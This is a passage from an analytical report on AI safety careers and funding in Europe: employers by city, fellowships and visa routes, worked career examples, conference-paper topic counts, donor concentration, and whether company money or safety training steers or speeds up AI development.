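- Zurich has ETH, a Google DeepMind office and an Anthropic office, though Anthropic mainly hires there for work on building models.
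- Paris has SaferAI, the bodies behind France's evaluation institute, and CeSIA, an AI safety centre that grew out of a student movement at four elite colleges.
- Prague has a university group on complex systems and GoodAI.
- Tübingen has three group leaders in AI safety at one institute, which makes it probably the best place in Germany for a doctorate in the narrow field.
- Berlin has less technical research. The WZB will host a project on the politics of alignment, and the Foresight Institute has announced a shared workspace for people who use AI in science and safety.

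A researcher who loses a job in any of these cities may have only one or two other specialised employers nearby, while in London she could apply to half a dozen without moving house. London's higher rents offset some of that advantage, since £1,150 a week buys much more in Prague.

The essay's remedy is to start with volunteer groups in single cities, grow them into national organisations and eventually link those up. For example, Effective Altruism Switzerland, part of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, grew out of a local group in Geneva and now has offices in Zurich. AI Safety Bulgaria's volunteers instead began with online courses for the whole country in 2024, and started building an in-person network in Sofia only in 2025. Such groups can introduce people to the field cheaply, but they can't pay anyone to stay in it. A good student in Sofia will still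 need to leave unless a university there hires someone to supervise her.

### Between Europe and the United States

Nobody seems to have counted how many AI safety researchers move between Europe and the United States. For AI as a whole, Dealroom finds that the net flow of people from Europe to the United States is at its lowest in a decade. More people still leave than arrive, and the low net figure doesn't show whether fewer Europeans are going or more are coming back. Dealroom estimates people's origins from their education, early jobs, names and languages, which must produce many errors. It published the figures with Prosus, a technology investor that wants more money to go into European AI.

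According to Dealroom, Europe has about 28,000 AI researchers in academia and the United States has 22,000, but American companies employ 39,000 and European companies 28,000. A European safety researcher who wants a university career has good reasons to stay, while moving to California greatly widens the choice of company jobs.

California probably draws AI safety researchers more strongly than it draws AI researchers in general. Most MATS fellows work in Berkeley, and Anthropic prioritises growing its alignment team in San Francisco. MATS provides J-1 visas (American exchange visas) for Berkeley. It suggests London to people who have trouble getting one, but offers no visa help there, so London is an option only for those who can already work in Britain. A fellow can also spend 12 weeks in Berkeley and then do the 6- to 12-month extension from Europe.

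A permanent move to the US has become harder. Singh notes that in 2025 the US government introduced a $100,000 fee for a visa that technology companies use to hire foreign staff. A frontier lab can afford that for someone it badly wants, but a non-profit with ten employees almost certainly can't.

### Eva, a graduate in Ljubljana

Eva is a hypothetical 25-year-old Slovenian who finished a master's in computer science at the University of Ljubljana this summer. She programs well in Python, has trained a few small models, and has €4,000 in savings. Her university is unlikely to be on the list for Britain's High Potential Individual visa, so she probably can't use it, and she can't apply for the Anthropic fellowship.

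MATS opens applications for summer 2027 on 17 December, and Eva could go to Berkeley on a J-1 visa with housing included. If it turns her down, she should try again, since returning applicants do better than first-time applicants, though much of that may be because the most determined people reapply. She has missed LASR's September deadline for the winter round, but LASR would help with a visa for a later one. In the meantime, she can work through ARENA's course at home for free.

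Her chance at each fellowship is small, so she should also write to possible doctoral supervisors now. The ELLIS deadline has passed, but many groups in Germany, Switzerland and Sweden hire throughout the year, and she needs no visa for any of them. A full-time German contract would pay her about £950 a week for several years, far more in total than any fellowship. She could still move towards alignment later if her supervisor works on something adjacent, such as language model security.

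If she starts in autumn 2027 and takes four years, she will finish at about 30, still young enough for the youth scheme. A doctorate from a university such as ETH or the Technical University of Munich should also qualify her for the High Potential Individual visa. By then she could apply to AISI or a frontier lab, which would sponsor her anyway.

### Priya, an engineer in London

Priya is also invented. She is 39, British, and has spent 15 years building software, most recently at a bank that pays her £110,000 a year, or about £2,100 a week. She has two children and a mortgage, so she is worried about a large drop in income, but not about visas.

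A London doctoral stipend of £23,805 would be about a fifth of her salary. LASR Labs takes people like her, and its past participants include engineers with a decade at Google, but the 13 weeks would cost her around £12,500 in lost pay before tax. The Anthropic fellowship pays slightly more than the bank does, but it ends after four months, and roughly two-thirds of fellows don't get a job at Anthropic and have to find something else.

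She could also ask for a part-time place at MATS. It lets exceptionally strong candidates with other responsibilities work 20 hours a week, and reduces the stipend in proportion, to about £600 a week. If the bank let her work half-time for 12 weeks, she would earn about £1,650 a week from both. But few people get this arrangement, and 20 hours a week is not much time for a research project.

Priya should apply directly for engineering jobs before trying any of these routes. Apollo Research has advertised for people to build its testing tools, and offered £144,000 to £189,000 for a security researcher. Google DeepMind has sought engineers to work on its safeguards, asking for five years of software development experience but no publications. AISI had no technical vacancies in November but may well have some next year. These applications would take evenings and perhaps a few days' leave. She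 could spend the first of those evenings building a small test of an AI agent in Inspect, as Apollo suggests.

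## How do these sources of money shape what is studied?

Most safety papers at the leading machine-learning conferences now come from researchers with no known link to a specialised safety organisation or funder. By contrast, many of the fellowships and charities in London depend on one donor, Coefficient Giving, and on mentors from frontier labs. Companies, universities and donors clearly favour different topics, but there is much less evidence that their money changes what any particular researcher studies.

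### What 55,794 conference papers show

The 8.3% figure for safety's share of conference papers in 2026 comes from a study of all 55,794 main-conference papers accepted by ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and by NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify each paper by its title and abstract as AI safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The safety class covers misalignment and risks from the most advanced models, so it is closer to Google DeepMind's idea of the field than to ETO's. Papers by Lena, the hypothetical doctoral student in Munich who works on medical image classifiers, would probably be in the reliability class.

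Each safety paper then got one of 17 topics. To identify the safety organisations, training programmes and funders connected to each paper, the team searched its full text for names from a list of them. A language model checked each match, because a paper can mention MATS without being connected to it.

The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of all papers counted that year) to 101 in 2023 (1.5%) and 999 in 2026 (8.3%), even though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS. Interpretability and alignment training make up nearly half of all 2,328 safety papers. The table shows some of the largest and smallest topics.

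| Topic | Aim | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Understand what happens inside a model | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | Train a model to behave as intended | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | Resist inputs designed to fool a model | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | Find weaknesses by attacking a model | 286 | 12% |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm when AI systems interact | 45 | 2% |
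| Scheming and deception | Detect models that hide their goals | 34 | 1% |
| AI control | Stay safe even if a model is hostile | 9 | 0.4% |

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, far more than any other donor that specialises in safety but only about 5% of the total. The next philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund with 10 papers and the Future of Life Institute with 8.

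In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder on the team's list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%, excluding 45 papers whose full text the team could not retrieve. Nine papers are too few for a good baseline, so a better comparison is with 2019 to 2025 as a whole. About 600 of some 2,300 papers had a link across all years, and subtracting the 2026 papers leaves roughly 450 of 1,350, or a third. The specialised organisations publish more every year, but everyone else's output is growing faster.

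A paper with no link to a safety funder may still have substantial public funding. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used acknowledgements to trace the funding of about 49,800 papers at ten AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 51% had public or non-profit funding and 10% had company funding. The most frequent funders in the surrounding citation network were the EU's Horizon 2020 programme, Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the German Research Foundation. General European science funding therefore supports a lot of AI research, probably including many safety papers.

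The conference study's line between safety and reliability is fuzzy, and using a different model or set of instructions would move it. The team also chose the list of organisations itself, and estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations with them. A bigger problem is that many safety researchers publish reports, preprints and blog posts instead of conference papers. AISI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all work on AI control, yet the study found only nine papers on it. The topic table therefore describes conferences much better than it describes how safety donors spend their money.

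The study doesn't give separate results for Europe. They can't be worked out from organisation names, because Google DeepMind and MATS both have people in London and California. The code is public and every paper links to its page on the reviewing site OpenReview, so someone could add the authors' countries. For now, the closest figures are in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which uses a much broader definition of safety. Between 2017 and 2022, 19% of safety articles had a European author. Among the most-cited tenth of articles, the share was 15%, compared with 58% for the United States.

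### Does one dominant donor narrow the field?

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026, has estimates for the main philanthropic funders worldwide.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
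| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |

With a few smaller funders included, Coefficient Giving provided nearly three-quarters of the money in 2025 and should provide a little over half in 2026. These figures are best guesses that include policy work and count some money twice when one funder gives to another.

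In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) compares Coefficient Giving's position to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. If Coefficient Giving turns a project down, often nobody else can afford to become its main funder. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. An organisation that asks this may drop a project before applying, so even a complete list of rejected applications would understate the donor's influence. Lewars advises donors and runs a small fund, a conflict of interest he acknowledges. His argument also covers global health and animal welfare, so the meetings may not have been about AI safety.

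Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) is better evidence because it comes from the donor. In it, staff accept that their share of the funding is "concentrated" and ask others to correct their blind spots. For example, they say that technical safety research became more worthwhile as AI models improved, but that Coefficient Giving was slow to act on this and was still catching up in 2025. In the meantime, a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been supporting some of that research. One funder's judgement clearly held back a whole type of work, though nobody knows how many projects went without money because of the delay.

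Coefficient Giving also influences who enters the field. Its capacity-building team pays for training, courses and events, an approach that one member explains in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (March 2026). The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, mostly for work related to AI. In 2023, it surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked them to name the four biggest influences on their careers. Of these people, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team funded, a quarter named a university group, and 11% named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of alignment research.

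If newcomers join the same groups and read the same authors, they may well choose similar problems, even if no funder tells them to. But the survey can't show how common this is. The team found some respondents through the organisations it was asking about, and people may have been more likely to name a programme when its funder was asking the questions. The answers also mainly reflect 2020 to 2022.

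The best argument against worrying about reliance on one donor is that the field has outgrown that donor. About 95% of the safety papers in the conference study don't credit Open Philanthropy, and most of the recent growth comes from people outside the specialised organisations. Government money also adds variety, since AISI's Alignment Project and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which together have more than £80 million, chose their own topics.

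This is convincing for universities but less so for London's charities, because MATS and LISA are both among the biggest grantees of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding them, several London fellowships might have to find both new money and new office space.

Even in fellowship programmes, Coefficient Giving usually has little direct say over research topics, because mentors and fellows choose them together. It still has a large influence, because it decides which programmes can afford to run.

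More donors would probably mean more variety, judging by the existing donors' stated priorities. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, concentrates on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, is interested in restricting AI through measures such as speed limits and off-switches. European philanthropy hasn't filled many of the gaps in technical research. The European AI & Society Fund, according to its *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?*, pools money from 14 foundations and supports 30 organisations, but it pays for policy and advocacy by civil society groups.

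Having many independent funders carries a risk too. Lewars points out that a harmful project needs only one enthusiastic backer, and it is more likely to find one among many funders. New foundations might also hire the same small group of experienced grantmakers and reproduce their opinions. He therefore wants a handful of large, professional funders that share information, which seems a reasonable compromise.

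The conference study's data could provide a more direct test by comparing the topics of the 120 papers that credit Open Philanthropy with those of similar papers that don't. The study's main results don't include this comparison. Even a large difference would not show whether the donor changed researchers' plans or picked people who already had those plans.

The mix of donors is changing. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Safety researchers may soon depend less on one donor and more on donors whose wealth depends on the value of the AI companies those researchers study.

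### Do companies steer research towards their own needs?

Companies study a different mix of safety problems from universities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and six American universities. Of these, 1,178 were about safety and reliability. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while the universities produced most of the research on ethics and bias.

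Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to harm from AI products in use. Companies published far fewer papers overall, so the table gives matches per 1,000 papers.

| Subject | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 15 | 5 |
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and reward hacking | 4 | 4 |

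This is roughly what we would expect from commercial incentives. Customers quickly notice when a chatbot invents facts, while misinformation mostly harms other people. But companies gave persuasion and flattery just as much attention as universities did, even though their business interests might have discouraged it. Some of the counts are very small, with only six company papers in the last row. Only 6% of university papers covered any of the high-risk areas in the search, compared with 4% of company papers, so something besides profit must be keeping researchers away.

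Strauss and colleagues blame the choice of research topics on both commercial incentives and a belief that catastrophic risks matter most. If the belief is the main reason, a company that employs alignment researchers is paying them to do work they would have chosen anyway. The paper can't separate the two explanations, and it includes no European universities.

#### Influence outside the companies

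The topics that company employees study don't necessarily spread to other researchers, though company-funded AI research does get a lot of attention. Gnewuch and Ruas found that, in AI research in general, the median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no recorded funding.

Their more striking comparison is misleading because it uses a different citation threshold for each group. They report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% of those with public or non-profit funding. These percentages are each group's h-index divided by its number of papers, so a company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, while one with public or non-profit funding needed 893.

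The evidence that company money narrows research is weak. Company-funded papers directed 77% of their citations to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% for other funded papers and 72% for unfunded ones. They cited each other more than average, but this tendency was even stronger among publicly funded papers and among unfunded papers. The data end in 2022, before most of the growth in safety research, and they leave out free computing and access to models, which companies often provide instead of cash.

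Companies may influence safety research more through their staff than through grants. In the conference study, Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 safety papers but led only 42, so they advise or join outside projects more often than they run their own. OpenAI researchers appear on 74 papers and Anthropic researchers on 51.

*What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis of co-authorship in 200 safety papers, found that academics and company researchers form distinct clusters. Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60% of those who did most to connect the network. Most had changed employers mid-career. A small number of people therefore carry ideas between companies and universities.

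A company mentor can have a lot of influence over a fellow's work. In the MATS megastream, for example, company researchers propose many of the projects, and fellows may later want a job with one of those companies. This probably affects what fellows study, but nobody has measured the effect, and it may be good for the research. A mentor who works on unreleased models knows which problems actually occur, and a fellow choosing freely might pick a less important one.

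University research topics seem to differ from companies' priorities. Google DeepMind has moved most of its interpretability effort elsewhere, and frontier labs in London are hiring for AI control, but at the conferences interpretability is the largest topic and control hardly appears. This is partly because control researchers often publish in other venues, and probably also because interpretability can be cheap to study. A doctoral student can examine the inside of a small open model with a few processors. The price of computing may shape university research as much as any funder's preferences.

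#### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is a good test of the worry that company money shapes what is studied, because the British government chose the projects and frontier labs helped pay for them. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the money, and Microsoft and Anthropic also contributed.

OpenAI's money almost certainly didn't influence what people proposed, because applications closed on 10 September 2025, five months before the company announced its grant. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* adds that the money paid for more projects from a pool that experts had already reviewed. Anthropic, by contrast, backed the fund from the start, and applicants knew this, but there is no sign that it had a say in individual decisions.

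The projects don't look like work to order either. LawZero's Scientist AI, for example, is nearly the opposite of the agents that OpenAI sells.

OpenAI says it wants outsiders to work on theoretical and exploratory ideas that don't fit any one company's plans, in case today's main methods stop working. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) independently makes a similar recommendation, that outside funders support different approaches from companies so that one wrong assumption doesn't undermine all the research. It found no company papers on multi-agent safety then. The Cooperative AI Foundation and AISI have since funded work on how AI systems interact, so philanthropic and public money can support subjects that companies neglect.

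The AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on the same companies to let it test their models before release, so in future rounds it may not want to fund research that embarrasses them. It can also offer grant holders API credits and regular discussions with its own alignment researchers. This support is useful, but it could pull projects towards questions that AISI and the companies already consider important. These are reasonable concerns, but so far there is no evidence that either has happened.

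Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, said in Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) that Britain shouldn't depend too much on foreign technology companies. Civo competes with Microsoft and Amazon. His warning was mainly about who owns data centres and controls national data, and it has little to do with which alignment projects win grants.

### Does safety training speed up AI development?

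Some critics think safety programmes make the problem worse, because some of their trainees go on to do "capabilities" research, which makes models more powerful.

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt complains that the careers charity 80,000 Hours lists jobs that help companies grow commercially, such as product engineers, prompt engineers and IT support staff. After he objected, the charity removed one of the posts he had named but kept the rest. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team funds 80,000 Hours, so the same donor funds both safety research and a service that, in Remmelt's view, works against it.

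The usual defence is that safety is the smaller field, so it grows proportionally more when both fields gain the same number of researchers. A commenter on the capacity-building essay illustrates this with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, the ratio is 10 to 1. If a programme then trains 1,000 people and half go into each field, there will be 10,500 and 1,500, a ratio of 7 to 1.

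The real split seems much better than half and half. Someone from MATS replied that its alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by 8 to 1. If the 900 graduates in the example above divided that way, the ratio would fall to 5.6 to 1. The same person guesses that one new safety researcher makes up for as many as 100 new capabilities researchers, or perhaps 10, but doesn't explain either number.

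In an older MATS survey, only one person, or 1.4% of alumni, reported doing capabilities work. A correction to the *MATS alumni impact analysis* lists two more who answered later. The three answers include a job on Anthropic's pre-training team and work with safety start-ups at a business incubator, so alumni differ in what they count as capabilities work.

Fellowship alumni working outside safety teams at frontier labs are too few to have sped up AI development much, unless they are exceptionally influential. Clay roughly estimates that there are 30 of them, which becomes 60 to 90 after allowing for the people he didn't find. That is less than 1% of the 11,000 or more staff Olson counted at four companies.

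A better argument than one based on headcounts is that safety research can itself make AI more powerful or easier to sell. Companies use alignment training to make models follow instructions, which customers also want. Strauss and colleagues credit applied alignment research with helping to make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent. One commenter on the essay worries that methods that work on today's models will encourage companies to release stronger ones, until the methods fail. On this view, a researcher on a safety team could speed up AI as much as a colleague who builds models.

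Progress in safety is also hard to measure. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety tests rose along with general ability. A company could improve those scores just by training a larger model, and then describe the result as safety research. A funder who pays for better scores on such tests may therefore be paying for capabilities, though this doesn't show that safety research speeds up AI.

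Another commenter makes the most serious accusation, that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of efforts to get people interested in catastrophic risk, and that if the companies are counted among the results, those efforts have probably done more harm than good. Oliver Habryka, who launched Lightcone Commons, considers this plausible but not obvious. He replies that anyone who blames the efforts for the companies should also credit them with decades of public concern about the risks. The capacity-building essay takes the same view, and argues that without the movement the world would face the same dangers with less preparation. Both sides are comparing the present with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe.

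Without comparison groups, neither critics nor defenders can tell whether fellows would have ended up in the same jobs anyway. If they would have, their programme deserves neither blame nor credit for those jobs.

Habryka's own test, which doesn't depend on that measurement, is whether a programme mainly sends people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI, or to places where their job is to help others understand what is happening. The answer may depend on where in Europe a graduate wants to live, since London has many specialised safety employers, while Anthropic's jobs in Zurich are mainly in building models.
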